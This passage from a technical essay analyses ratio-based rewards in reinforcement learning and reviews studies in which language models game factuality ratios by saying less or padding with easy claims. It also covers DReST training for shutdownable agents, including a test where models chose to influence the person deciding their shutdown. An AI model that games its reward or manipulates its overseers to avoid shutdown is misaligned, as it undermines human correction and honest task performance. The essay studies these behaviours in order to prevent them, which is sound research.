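| Precision and detail (w₁ = 0.01) | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| All three (w₁ = 0.01) | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
| All three (w₁ = 0.1) | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

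The model trained on precision alone made more supported claims than the original, contrary to the researchers' warning. This may be because precision was only about 56% after the first stage, so most claims more likely than that to be supported were worth adding. Saying less becomes more attractive as precision approaches 100%.

The low win rate points to another way of gaming the ratio. Besides avoiding hard items, an agent that controls its denominator can add easy ones. In an early experiment, the researchers asked a model who Leon Wildes was. It answered that he was an immigration attorney, said it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Similarly, a cleaning robot at 5/10 in a house full of broom cupboards could find and clean ten of them, reaching 15/20 without touching the five dirty rooms.

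Rewarding detail made this worse, and rewarding relevance largely corrected it. For their main model, Chen and colleagues set the weight on detail to zero and relied on precision and relevance. The relevance judge in training was much weaker than GPT-4o, so the higher win rate is some evidence that the model hadn't just learned to score well with one judge. But the table has no error bars, and the smaller differences between rewards could be due to chance.

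Amatya and colleagues didn't reproduce these gains, but they used only a tenth of the original training, so their results are weak evidence about what the full training would do. Precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 points on general questions, and the number of supported claims fell slightly on both.

They also found that Chen and colleagues' reward rises with the number of true but irrelevant claims in an answer, and concluded that a model can exploit this. In their own run, 36% of biographies contained such claims. That was the lowest share among the methods that produced long answers, which ranged up to 46%, so there is no sign that this reward made padding more common. The counts are also too high. Two of the researchers checked by hand a sample of the claims that the automatic filter had removed as irrelevant. Among the claims on which they agreed, only 55% really were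 irrelevant.

### When saying less costs correct claims

The clearest evidence of shorter answers comes from a stricter reward. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave a long answer a reward of 1 if every claim in it was correct and 0 otherwise, then subtracted small penalties for bad formatting and too little information.

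Rewarding an answer only when every claim is correct favours brevity more strongly than N/D does. If each claim is correct with probability 0.9, independently of the others, the expected value of N/D is 0.9 for any number of claims. The chance that every claim is correct is 0.9 for one claim, 0.59 for five and 0.35 for ten.

Wang and colleagues report the number of claims per answer and the share that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the number of correct claims, before and after training:

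| Model and test | All claims | Correct claims | Incorrect claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, biographies | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, general topics | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, supplied documents | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| MiMo-7B, biographies | 19.7 → 11.3 | 3.8 → 3.1 | 15.9 → 8.2 |
| MiMo-7B, general topics | 23.3 → 15.9 | 19.7 → 14.5 | 3.6 → 1.4 |
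| MiMo-7B, supplied documents | 14.2 → 5.4 | 12.1 → 5.1 | 2.1 → 0.3 |

The share of correct claims rose in all six rows, but the number of correct claims fell in five of them. For Qwen on biographies, training removed about ten incorrect claims per answer and added a correct one, which almost any designer would welcome. On general topics, the same model lost six correct claims while removing two incorrect ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much harm an incorrect claim does compared with the good a correct one does, which the ratio doesn't measure.

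A room stays dirty if the robot never finds it, but a false claim that a language model leaves out misleads nobody. So a model that says less may be doing what its designer wants, and the designer needs both counts to tell whether it is.

Wang and colleagues regarded some of the short answers as reward hacking and tried two other ways to discourage them. One gave a reward when a judge found the answer more informative than the original model's. This didn't make the answers much longer. They suspect the judge still preferred short answers because the original model's long ones contained so many errors. The other rewarded the number of claims relative to the original model's answer, whether or not the claims were true. This made the answers longer, but accuracy fell below that of the other methods on all three tests.

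A model may also learn to decline questions before it learns to answer more of them correctly. On short trivia questions, where declining earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0, MiMo's rate of wrong answers dropped quickly in the first 40 training steps while its accuracy barely rose. Accuracy improved noticeably only after the rate of wrong answers had levelled off. A designer who stopped training early would mostly get a model that declines more often.

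Other factuality rewards contain a denominator that the model can influence. The reward in *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) adds the correctness of the final answer to the average factuality of the model's N reasoning steps. A model could raise that average by writing extra steps that are obviously true. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead prepares a checklist of facts for each question before training, so the model can't shorten the list by saying less.

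### A denominator the agent is free to choose

In some tasks, the designer doesn't want the agent to care which denominator it gets. For example, an agent that can earn more by running for longer has a reason to stop people from switching it off. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) uses this indifference to train agents that don't resist being shut down. Its reward is called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST), where a trajectory is one run through the task.

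Cullen and colleagues, who trained the coin-collecting agents described earlier with this reward, give an example with two coins. The run normally ends after two steps, and pressing a button adds a third. The agent can reach a coin worth 2 without pressing the button, but it needs the extra step to reach a coin worth 4.

If the reward is the raw value of the coins, it tends to favour pressing the button, because a longer run often gives the agent time to collect more coins. In one of Thornley and colleagues' grids, however, the most valuable coin was available only on the short run, and agents trained on raw values consistently chose that run.

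DReST instead rewards a coin of value c with c/m, where m is the most the agent could collect in a run of its chosen length:

| Run | Coin collected | m | Raw reward | c/m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Long | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

The best short run and the best long run now earn the same reward. The agent still loses half its reward if it takes the smaller coin on a long run. These figures leave out the ordinary time discount, which DReST applies to both the coins and m.

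The cleaning robot has the same freedom, since it can get a perfect score whether it finds one room or twenty. This is a problem for its designer, who wants it to find many rooms. Thornley and colleagues want the agent to be indifferent to length, so for them the equal scores are an advantage.

### The discount for repeating a length

With c/m alone, an agent could still press the button every time, because it would lose nothing by doing so. Thornley and colleagues want it to choose at random, since they count an agent that always picks one length as preferring it. The agent therefore plays the same grid many times in a row, and each reward is

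0.9 to the power (a − (i − 1)/k), times c/m

where i is the number of the current episode in the round, a is how many earlier episodes in the round had the same length, and k is the number of lengths available. The factor is 1 in the first episode. If the agent then repeats its choice, the factor in the second episode is 0.95, and if it switches, it is 1.05.

For an agent that always takes the best coin for its chosen length, the expected total over 32 episodes is:

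| How the agent chooses between two lengths | Expected total |
|---|---|
| Always the same length | 15.9 |
| One length with probability 0.75 | 29.3 |
| Each length with probability 0.5 | 32.7 |

An agent that remembered its earlier choices could alternate and earn 32.9.

In this example, the discount for repetition would make the agent choose nearly evenly at random even without dividing by m. If the agent earned the raw values of 2 and 4, multiplied by the same factor, it would do best by pressing the button with a probability of about 0.54. Dividing by m removes the remaining preference for the long run.

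Thornley and colleagues prove that if a round has more than one episode, any policy that maximises the expected reward collects as many coins as possible for each length and chooses all available lengths with equal probability. The discount factor is always positive, so collecting a larger share of the available coins raises the reward at any length, and an optimal agent always earns the full c/m of 1. The agent can't tell the episodes of a round apart, so it must use the same probabilities in all of them. The proof then takes a policy that chooses one length more often than another and makes their probabilities equal in the last episode, then in the one before it, and so on back to the first. Each change raises the expected reward, so unequal probabilities can't be optimal.

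### Setting m before the length is known

In the coin grids, the starting layout determines m for each possible length. A designer can calculate both values, 2 for a short run and 4 for a long one, before the episode begins and pick the right one when the run ends. Thornley and colleagues describe applying the discount for repetition this way, after observing the length of the run. This also works for a coin that the agent collects before it presses the button, if the designer holds back the reward until the length is certain.

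Cullen and colleagues also show the agent the starting layout throughout the episode, because m and k depend on it. The agent can therefore learn which denominator goes with each length, unlike a robot that can't see D. Only the repetition factor depends on something the agent can't see.

For larger tasks, calculating m exactly may be impractical. To test how accurate m needs to be, Thornley and colleagues left it out. Each length had one coin, with the first worth 1 and the second worth between 0.01 and 100. They measured neutrality, which is how evenly the agent chose between the lengths on a scale from 0 to 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the second coin was worth between 0.1 and 10. At 0.5, an agent chooses one length about 89% of the time, so the agents still made both choices, but some had a strong preference. An estimate of m that is wrong by a factor of ten for one length would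 have a similar effect.

Another difficulty is that m is the most any agent could collect, and the agent in training may collect much less. If it collects half the maximum on long runs and all of it on short runs, c/m favours short runs. In one of Thornley and colleagues' grids, agents never learned to reach the most valuable coin, which required a long run. Their neutrality was still high, so the discount for repetition seems to have outweighed the difference in c/m.

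### What the experiments found

Thornley and colleagues first trained agents with tables instead of neural networks. In their main grid, the DReST agents had an average neutrality of 0.99, and agents trained on raw coin values had 0.20. Usefulness, the share of the available coin value that an agent collects for its chosen length, was 0.90 for the DReST agents and 0.94 for the others.

Cullen and colleagues then trained neural networks with two actor-critic algorithms, PPO and A2C, for 100 million steps on 976 grids, and tested them on 200 others:

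| Average over five runs | PPO, raw coins | PPO, DReST | A2C, raw coins | A2C, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness, training grids | 0.947 | 0.886 | 0.911 | 0.921 |
| Usefulness, test grids | 0.667 | 0.742 | 0.635 | 0.742 |
| Neutrality, test grids | 0.000 | 0.747 | 0.000 | 0.769 |

The DReST agents passed the other agents' test scores within the first 10 million steps. Cullen and colleagues say the agents trained on raw coins were ahead on the training grids, but their figures show this only for PPO.

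They suggest that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from overfitting. Another possible explanation is the division by m. Raw coin values differ from grid to grid, so grids with valuable coins can dominate a shared critic's loss. Dividing by m gives every grid a maximum of 1. The results can't separate these explanations, because the DReST agents had both the division and the discount for repetition, and the other agents had neither. With PPO, the two groups also differed in learning rate and in the size of the bonus for random choices, but with A2C they did not. Training some agents on c/m without the discount, and others on raw coins with the discount, would show which change matters.

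The measure may also favour the DReST agents. Usefulness is the average of c/m, which is part of what the DReST agents were trained to maximise, while the other agents were trained to maximise total coin value. Ranking the agents by total coin value might give a different order.

Cullen and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on written versions of the two-coin choice. On 1,000 new prompts, the model trained on raw coins always pressed the button and took the larger coin. The DReST model pressed the button 436 times and always took the best coin for the length it had chosen. Its neutrality was 0.97, but it took considerably longer than the other model to reach full usefulness.

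A final test gave the models a chance to influence the person who decides when to shut them down. In the example prompt, a model that left the person alone would collect 21 coins if it was shut down early and 46 if late. Influencing the person made a late shutdown more likely but reduced these amounts to 8 and 30. The expected total was 24.5 coins with influence and 23.5 without. The model trained on raw coins chose influence in 91% of 100 such prompts, and the DReST model did so in 47%.

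That is a large reduction, but the theory behind DReST predicts 0%. An agent without a preference about length should compare the coins for each length separately, and leaving the person alone is better at both lengths. With only two options, 47% is close to what choosing at random would give. The DReST model had learned to choose at random between pressing a button and leaving it alone, and it may have treated the person as another button. A prompt whose two options had the same chances of early and late shutdown but different numbers of coins would show whether the model compares the coins in this kind of choice.

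## Dividing by a number the agent cannot move

A robot rewarded with N/D can protect its score by leaving doors shut, because its searching determines the divisor. The simplest repair is for the designer to choose a positive divisor C before the episode starts. The robot then earns ΔN/C at each step, where ΔN is the number of rooms it cleaned in that step.

If the designer knows the total number of rooms in the house, C can be that number, and the total reward is then the share of the rooms that the robot cleaned. In a task where the agent reduces some quantity, such as the complexity of a circuit, C can be the starting value of that quantity. C can also be the number of steps in the episode or any other measure of the problem's size that the agent can't affect.

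With C = 100, the robot earns 0.01 for every room it cleans, whether it is the first or the hundredth. A robot that cleans 100 rooms as it finds them now gets half its reward from the first fifty, compared with 87% under the gain payment, ΔN/D. The reward for cleaning a room no longer depends on N or D, so a critic that doesn't receive them as inputs no longer has to average over their possible values. Given a choice between a single dirty room and a wing where it can clean three, the robot should now choose the wing whether its record is 2/10 or 9/10.

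The rewards are still small enough that a critic's errors can hide them. But they are equally small everywhere, so the designer can multiply them all by 100 to make the reward 1 per room. Multiplying ΔN/D by 100 would make the reward 10 per room at D = 10 but only 1 at D = 100.

Rescaling the reward also rescales the noise from luck in the cleaning, so it helps only against things that don't grow with the reward, such as a fixed bonus for random choices.

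### Why one constant leaves the ranking alone

Let G be the return of an episode when each room earns 1. Dividing every reward by C gives

r₀/C + γr₁/C + γ²r₂/C + … = G/C

Let J(π) be the expected return of a policy π. Since C is the same in every episode, it comes outside the expectation:

E[G/C] = E[G]/C = J(π)/C

Dividing every policy's J by the same positive number preserves the ranking of all policies, including the poor ones. This holds for random environments and for any discount factor. The argument fails for D, because D differs between episodes in ways that depend on the policy, so 1/D can't come outside the expectation.

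Few other changes to a reward are sure to leave the ranking of policies unchanged. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) cites a theorem that two rewards rank all policies identically if and only if they differ by some combination of three changes: multiplying by a positive constant, adding the kind of shaping reward described earlier, and moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing the action's average reward.

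Adding a constant to every reward can change which policy is best. *Reward Centering* (2024) gives the example of a grid where every step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches a goal, so the best policy is to take the shortest route. Adding 1 to every reward makes all rewards zero, and every route is then equally good.

### A different constant for each house

The total number of rooms varies between houses, so a designer who uses it as C divides by 5 in one house and by 50 in another. The proof still applies within each house, so the best policy does not change if the robot can tell the houses apart and has enough capacity to learn a separate behaviour for each.

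A robot that has just arrived in an unknown house may not be able to tell. Suppose it must choose between two search plans, and that both sizes of house are equally common:

| | Cleaned in the 5-room house | Cleaned in the 50-room house | Average number | Average share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search nearby rooms | 5 | 30 | 17.5 | 0.80 |
| Search distant rooms | 3 | 40 | 21.5 | 0.70 |

The robot should search distant rooms if both houses share one constant, and nearby rooms if each house has its own. The designer has to decide whether a room in a large house matters as much as a room in a small one.

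The constants also determine how much each house influences the training of a shared network. Suppose the critic's prediction is off by 10% of the maximum return in both houses. If each room gives a reward of 1, the errors are 0.5 and 5, and the large house accounts for 99% of the squared error. If each room's reward is instead its share of the house, both errors are 0.1 and the houses contribute equally. But because the houses differ in size, giving them the same maximum return makes one room worth 0.2 in the small house and only 0.02 in the large one, so the critic may again fail to learn the value of a single room in the large house.

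*Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (2025), which trains one large value network on many tasks, reports that differences in reward size unintentionally prioritise some tasks over others. Normalising the rewards only partly solved this. The gradients were better balanced when the network divided the possible values into ranges and predicted a probability for each, with a loss that measures how badly these probabilities fit. The gradient on each output then depends on how much probability is in the wrong range, which can't exceed 1 however large the rewards are. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026), which trains a simulated humanoid on many tasks, drops reward normalisation and predicts both rewards and values as probabilities over ranges.

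### What the designer gives up

A robot that earns ΔN/C tries to clean as many rooms as possible, and D no longer affects its reward. This matches the ratio exactly if the final D is the same in every episode. Reward per step in fixed-length episodes is an example, since every policy takes the same number of steps. If the final D varies between episodes but the agent cannot influence it, the designer can set C to each episode's final D, provided it is known in advance.

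When the agent does influence D, the ratio and the fixed-denominator reward can favour different behaviour. With a fixed denominator, a final record of 10/12 beats 9/10 although its ratio is lower, which many designers would consider an improvement. In the house with 20 dirty rooms, the ratio favoured stopping after the first room. With C = 20, stopping there earns 0.05 and searching everywhere earns about 0.95, so the robot no longer benefits from leaving doors shut. The difference is large enough to show up even in a poor critic's estimates.

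The repair works less well when D measures something the designer wants to limit. Suppose one robot collects 10 pieces of trash with 2 units of energy and another collects 11 pieces with 10 units. The ratio favours the first by 5 to 1.1, but dividing by the battery's capacity favours the second, because the capacity is the same however much energy the robot uses. A language model that received a fixed reward for each correct claim and no penalty for incorrect ones would likewise have an incentive to write as many claims as it could.

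### Dividing by the size of the problem

The proof does not cover how fast an agent learns. *On the Importance of Reward Design*, the study of an agent that tunes a search algorithm, trained a separate agent for each problem size n and divided the reward by n. The divisor was therefore constant throughout each training run, so the results provide a test of how such a divisor affects learning speed.

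In the OneMax task, a genetic algorithm must find a hidden string of n bits, and the only feedback on each guess is the number of correct bits. In every round, the agent chooses a number λ that determines how many variants of the current string the algorithm tries. The reward is the number of newly correct bits minus the number of guesses in that round (about 2λ).

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* tested the agent's policy every 2,000 training steps and counted how often it came close to a good policy derived from theory. At n = 100, dividing by n raised this hitting rate from 0.05 to 0.29, but the rate fell to 0.18 over the second half of training and 0.09 over the last quarter. At n = 200 and n = 300, the rate was zero with or without the division.

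The researchers point out that the penalty for guesses dominates the reward and pushes the agent towards λ = 1, where it often got stuck. But dividing by n shrinks the gain and the penalty by the same factor, so it can't correct that imbalance. A likelier reason for the improvement is that the values the network had to learn fell from the hundreds to single digits, which the Adam optimiser can reach in fewer updates.

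Subtracting a constant from every reward worked at the larger sizes. With 5 subtracted, the best policies at n = 200 needed 1,134 guesses on average, compared with 1,409 for the original reward, 1,364 after division by n, and 1,249 for the theoretical policy. Adding a constant made the results worse. The researchers explain that subtraction pushes the true values below the network's initial estimates. Actions the agent has rarely tried then look better than familiar ones, so it explores more.

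Subtraction also changes the goal, as in the grid example. At n = 100, the theoretical policy needs about 590 guesses spread over about 150 rounds. Subtracting 3 per round adds about 450 to the total penalty before discounting, which favors fewer rounds with more guesses in each. This pushes the agent away from λ = 1, so better exploration may not be the whole explanation.

The same group later found another cause of the failures. Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*, noted that a discount factor of 0.99 gives a planning horizon of about 100 steps, which is shorter than a typical run at n = 100. They retrained the Q-learning agents with other discount factors. The table shows the guesses per bit that the best policies needed, so lower is better:

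| | n = 50 | n = 100 | n = 200 | n = 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical policy | 5.48 | 5.93 | 6.24 | 6.30 |
| Original reward, γ = 0.99 | 5.43 | 6.44 | 7.05 | 8.62 |
| Divided by n, γ = 0.99 | 5.11 | 5.84 | 6.82 | 6.17 |
| Constant subtracted, γ = 0.99 | 4.92 | 5.44 | 5.72 | 5.99 |
| Original reward, γ = 1 | 4.93 | 5.50 | 5.86 | 6.03 |
| Divided by n, γ = 1 | 4.91 | 5.40 | 5.71 | 6.10 |

Without discounting (γ = 1), policies trained on the original reward beat the theoretical policy at every size, and dividing by n made little further difference. Discounting had shrunk the apparent penalty for a long run, which favours rounds with λ = 1 that use few guesses. Subtracting a constant increases that penalty again. Consistent with this reading, the subtraction was harmful at γ = 1, where the best policies at n = 100 needed 5.63 guesses per bit with it and 5.50 without it.

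The figures describe the best policies found during training, not the final ones. The result for division by n at size 300 is also uncertain, because the earlier study's figure works out to 6.93 guesses per bit, not 6.17.

Nguyen and colleagues also trained agents with PPO, the actor-critic algorithm. At n = 300, dividing by n improved their best policies only from 8.53 to 8.04 guesses per bit. One would expect a small effect, because their PPO setup already divided the advantages by their spread in each batch, which cancels a constant divisor in the policy's update.

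### Dividing by another policy's result

When problems differ in more than their size, the designer can measure how hard each one is by letting a reference policy solve it. Park, Bakhtiyar and Park (2021), in *ScheduleNet*, did this for a network that divides tasks among several workers, such as cities among travelling salesmen, so that the last worker finishes as early as possible. If the network's schedule takes time M and the reference policy's schedule takes time B on the same problem, the reward is

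(B − M)/B = 1 − M/B

B doesn't depend on the choices the network makes in that episode, so the shorter schedule always earns more. But B determines how much more. For two schedules that take 90 and 100 hours, the rewards are:

| Reference time B | Reward for 90 hours | Reward for 100 hours | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −8.00 | −9.00 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.01 |

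Park and colleagues warn that a weak reference policy can leave almost no learning, because the normalised time becomes nearly zero, and that a strong one can make training unstable. They present this as intuition and give no figures. More precisely, with a very slow reference, the reward approaches 1 and the difference in reward between schedules approaches zero.

Real reference policies also differ much less than those in the table. On a public set of travelling-salesmen problems, the worst method tested took 31% longer than the best on average. Swapping one for the other as the reference would change the differences between rewards by less than a third.

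Subtracting B probably matters more than the division. Park and colleagues trained without a critic, so B took the place of the critic's prediction. If the reference is always much slower or much faster than the network, the updates vary far more, as they would with a critic that has no access to D.

They used the network's own current policy as the reference, taking the most probable choice at every step instead of sampling one. This reference is never much better or worse than the network, and it improves as the network does. They also report that dividing by B made learning much more stable when the size of the map varied, which is when a separate constant for each problem should help.

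### A changing divisor that works

A divisor can change during an episode without changing which action is best. Usunier and colleagues used such a divisor in their StarCraft battles. Let zₜ be the number of units left at step t and rₜ the reward for the step. They define a normalised return Hₜ by working backwards from the end of the battle:

Hₜ = (rₜ + zₜ₊₁Hₜ₊₁) / zₜ

If the battle ends after step 3, this gives

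H₃ = r₃/z₃

H₂ = (r₂ + z₃ · r₃/z₃)/z₂ = (r₂ + r₃)/z₂

H₁ = (r₁ + z₂ · (r₂ + r₃)/z₂)/z₁ = (r₁ + r₂ + r₃)/z₁

Each later scale cancels, so Hₜ is the whole future return divided by the current scale, zₜ. This scale depends only on the present state, so it is the same for every action available at step t. Dividing the actions' values by the same positive number doesn't change their order, even though the number will be different at the next step.

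Dividing each reward by its own scale doesn't have this property. Suppose ten units are left now and five will be left at the next step. One attack does 20 damage now and none later, and another does none now and 12 at the next step:

| | Attack now | Attack later |
|---|---|---|
| Total damage | 20 | 12 |
| Whole return divided by current scale | 20/10 = 2.0 | 12/10 = 1.2 |
| Each reward divided by its own scale | 20/10 = 2.0 | 12/5 = 2.4 |

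The weaker attack scores higher only in the last row. The reward that divided by the number of rooms still dirty had the same fault, which is why a gamble between 80 and 100 clean rooms scored higher than a certain 90. If the designer instead gives a reward of 1 per clean room and divides the whole future return by the number of dirty rooms left, both plans are worth 0.9 at the start.

In Q-learning, the rule divides the reward by zₜ and multiplies the next state's value by zₜ₊₁/zₜ. Usunier and colleagues compare this ratio to a discount factor that adapts to the battle, since it falls below 1 whenever units die. The ratio converts the next state's value to the current state's scale, for example from a value per five units to one per ten, so it doesn't make later damage count for less, as ordinary discounting does. A designer who left out the ratio would again be dividing each reward by its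 own scale.

The normalisation doesn't change the order of actions within each state, but it can change how a shared network trades off performance between states. A policy-gradient learner that uses Hₜ gives more weight to late states, when few units are left, than one that uses the original return. If the same parameters control early and late behaviour, the learner may make a different trade-off between them. Usunier and colleagues don't report any training without the normalisation, so we can't tell from their results how much it helped.

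The method also preserves the original goal, which here is a sum of rewards. If the cleaning robot earned 1 per room and the designer divided its future return by the current D, the robot would still maximise N rather than N/D.

### Estimating the divisor during training

A designer who doesn't know a suitable scale in advance can estimate it from the rewards the agent receives. Schaul, Ostrovski and colleagues (2021), in *Return-based Scaling*, do this for critics that learn one step at a time. Such a critic corrects its prediction by the temporal-difference error, which is the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, minus the current prediction. Their method divides this error by σ, where

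σ² = Var(R) + Var(γ) · E[G²]

R is the reward for a step and G is the return. The discount factor γ has a variance because the method sets it to zero on the last step of an episode, when no future rewards remain.

Suppose the robot cleans one room in each of 100 steps and earns 0.01 per room, without discounting. The rewards are all equal, so Var(R) is zero, and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards would mean dividing by zero. Var(γ) is 0.0099 and E[G²] is about 0.338, so σ is about 0.058. If each room earned 1 instead, σ would be about 5.8. In both cases, an error of one room's reward is about 0.17 after dividing by σ.

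Dividing the error instead of the reward keeps the critic's predictions in their original units. If the designer divided the rewards and the estimated scale later doubled, every prediction the critic had already learned would be twice as large as it should be.

Schaul and colleagues tested the method on 57 Atari games, with one training run per game. When the network predicted a single value function, scaling did not meaningfully change the scores. They attribute this mainly to the Adam optimizer. When one network learned ten value functions at once, with different discount factors and versions of the reward, scaling improved the scores greatly. Without scaling, differences in discount factor alone typically made the losses differ by a factor of about 100. The divisor thus mattered mainly when it changed the balance between value functions that shared a network.

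Dividing by the spread of the critic's recent errors can destabilize learning. As the critic improves, its errors shrink and so does the divisor, which magnifies whatever noise remains. Schaul and colleagues call this noise amplification and demonstrated it with a linear model whose correct output was always zero. The plain version learned this, but the version that divided by its recent errors improved quickly at first and then became unstable. Its error jumped by a factor of about 1,000, and the cycle kept repeating. The σ that Schaul and colleagues use avoids the problem because it depends on rewards and returns, which don't vanish as the predictions improve.

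The estimate can also follow recent data too closely. In the game Asterix, the score resets when it reaches one million, which gives the agent a reward of −1,000,000. Pop-Art, the method from *Learning values across many orders of magnitude*, tracks the scale of recent targets, and its performance collapsed repeatedly in this game. Return-based scaling computes σ from all the data since the start of training, and it stayed stable. Because this σ responds slowly to a sudden large reward, return-based scaling also computes σ for the current batch and uses the larger of the two.

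*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, warns that the standard deviation of advantages within a small batch is a noisy divisor. For independent, normally distributed advantages, the estimate from a batch of m samples is typically off by about 1/√(2m) of the true value, which is 25% for 8 samples, 9% for 64 and under 2% for 2,048.

*K-Score* (2026) criticises running estimates because their behaviour depends on how quickly old data is discounted, and because they don't account for their own uncertainty as the policy, and with it the rewards, changes. It replaces them with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements. The filter estimates its own uncertainty and gives new data more weight when that uncertainty is high. A designer must still specify how fast the rewards are likely to change and how noisy they are, so some of the tuning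 remains.

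## Charging a set price for the denominator

A fixed divisor takes D out of the reward altogether. That suits a designer who wants the robot to find many rooms, but not one who wants it to save time or energy. Such a designer can charge the robot for each unit it adds to D. The formula for the change in a ratio, (ΔN − F·ΔD)/D, already includes a charge of this kind, but the charge follows the robot's own ratio F, and the division by D shrinks it. Dropping the division and replacing F with a price ρ that stays the same throughout the episode gives the relative reward

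r − ρδ

where r is what a step adds to N and δ is what it adds to D.

With ρ = 0.5, the cleaning robot receives a reward of 1 for every room it cleans and a penalty of 0.5 for every room it finds. Neither amount depends on N or D, so the critic doesn't need N or D as inputs. With one step left, cleaning yields 1 more than waiting, whether D is 10 or 100. Without discounting, the rewards of an episode add up to N − ρD, apart from a constant for the starting room, so the total is the same whether the robot cleans or searches first.

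### The right price gives the best ratio

Let N and D be a policy's expected totals, with D always positive, and let ρ* be the highest ratio that any policy achieves. Every policy then satisfies N/D ≤ ρ*. Multiplying both sides by D and rearranging gives

N − ρ*D ≤ 0

No policy has a ratio above ρ*, so N − ρ*D is at most zero, and it equals zero exactly when the policy's ratio is ρ*. An agent that maximises the sum of r − ρ*δ therefore also maximises N/D.

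This result dates from the 1960s and is usually named after Werner Dinkelbach, who published a method based on it in 1967. *Optimal Nudging* (2015) restates it for agents whose actions have different costs, and attributes it to a 1962 paper by Charnes and Cooper. The proof needs a positive D because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* shows that with a negative D the agent has to minimise N − ρ*D instead, and that the problem splits into two if both N and D can have either sign.

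### Finding the price

The designer doesn't know ρ* in advance, because it is the ratio of the policy they are looking for. Dinkelbach's method starts with any price, finds the policy that maximises N − ρD, and uses that policy's ratio as the next price. Suppose a delivery robot can spend its days on short jobs, which deliver 4 parcels in 2 hours, or on long jobs, which deliver 9 parcels in 6 hours. Starting from a price of zero, the method takes three rounds:

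| Price ρ | Short job: 4 − 2ρ | Long job: 9 − 6ρ | Choice | Ratio of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 9 | Long | 1.5 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 0 | Short | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | −3 | Short | 2 |

In the last round the price no longer changes and the best value is zero, so 2 parcels per hour is the best ratio.

A price ρ below ρ* rises in every round until it reaches ρ*. At such a price, the policy with the best ratio has a value of (ρ* − ρ)D, which is positive. The policy that the method finds has at least that value, so its N − ρD is also positive and its ratio, which becomes the next price, is above ρ. If the starting price is above ρ*, the next price is at most ρ*, because it is a ratio that some policy achieves. At ρ = 5, for example, the jobs are worth −6 and −21, so the method picks the short job and moves to a price of 2. With a finite number of policies, the price reaches ρ* after finitely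 many rounds.

*Sharpe Ratio Optimization* proves that the method also converges quickly under mild conditions, one of which is that the best solution is unique. Each round multiplies the remaining error in the price by at most (D − D*)/D, where D is the denominator of the policy just found and D* is the best policy's denominator. This factor approaches zero as the policies approach the best one.

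Training a new policy to completion in every round would still be expensive. An agent can adjust its policy and its price together instead. If N′ and D′ are the derivatives of the expected totals with respect to one of the policy's parameters, the derivative of the ratio is

(N′ − (N/D)·D′)/D

When ρ equals the policy's current ratio, the derivative of N/D is the derivative of N − ρD divided by D. A small step that improves the relative reward, N − ρD, therefore also improves the ratio, and dividing by D changes only the size of the step.

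### What the price maximises

Since N and D in the proof are expected totals, the method maximises E[N]/E[D], not the average score per episode. The erratic robot from earlier ends half its episodes at 1/1 and half at 1/9, so its expected totals are 1 out of 5. The steady robot always cleans four rooms out of eight. At a price of 0.5, the erratic robot's relative reward is 1 − 0.5 × 5 = −1.5 and the steady robot's is 4 − 0.5 × 8 = 0. The relative reward therefore ranks the steady robot higher, although its average score is lower.

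For the same reason, the robot's record no longer affects its choices. Opening the door to a single dirty room and cleaning it earns 1 − ρ, and opening the wing of four rooms and cleaning three earns 3 − 4ρ. The wing is better whenever ρ is below 2/3, whether the robot has so far cleaned 2 of 10 rooms or 9 of 10. A designer who scores each episode separately would want the choice to depend on the record, and should use the change in N/D as the reward.

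Von Essen and Jobstmann compute a ratio for each run and then average the ratios. They contrast this with the work of Cyrus Derman, who divided one expected cost by another and required the second to be positive. In a task that never ends, the two methods give the same value if the policy produces the same long-run averages in every run.

Charging a price does not repair a ratio that has the wrong optimum. In the house with 20 dirty rooms, the robot reaches the best ratio, ρ* = 1, by stopping after its first room. At that price, each further room it finds subtracts 1 from its reward and adds 0.95 on average, so the robot stops searching, as it did under N/D. If the designer sets the price to 0.5 by hand, each further room adds a net 0.45 on average, and the robot searches the whole house. It is then trading rooms found against rooms cleaned at a rate the designer chose, rather than maximising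 the ratio.

He and colleagues' smaller rewards for language models had this form. The model earned 1 for each correct answer and lost p, the target confidence, for each attempt, so its record on other questions didn't affect whether it should attempt the next one.

### A denominator that is not a sum

The relative reward requires a denominator that grows by some amount at each step. The Sharpe ratio's denominator, the standard deviation, doesn't grow this way, because each return's distance from the mean depends on all the other returns. *Sharpe Ratio Optimization* therefore needs some extra steps in its method.

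It first squares the ratio, which gives the squared mean divided by the variance. This leaves the best policy unchanged if the best Sharpe ratio is positive and no policy has a negative ratio of equal or greater size. Dinkelbach's method then applies, with the variance as the denominator. Suppose a bold investment has a mean return of 2 and a variance of 4, and a cautious one has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.25:

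| Price of variance | Bold: 4 − 4 × price | Cautious: 1 − 0.25 × price | Choice | Squared Sharpe ratio |
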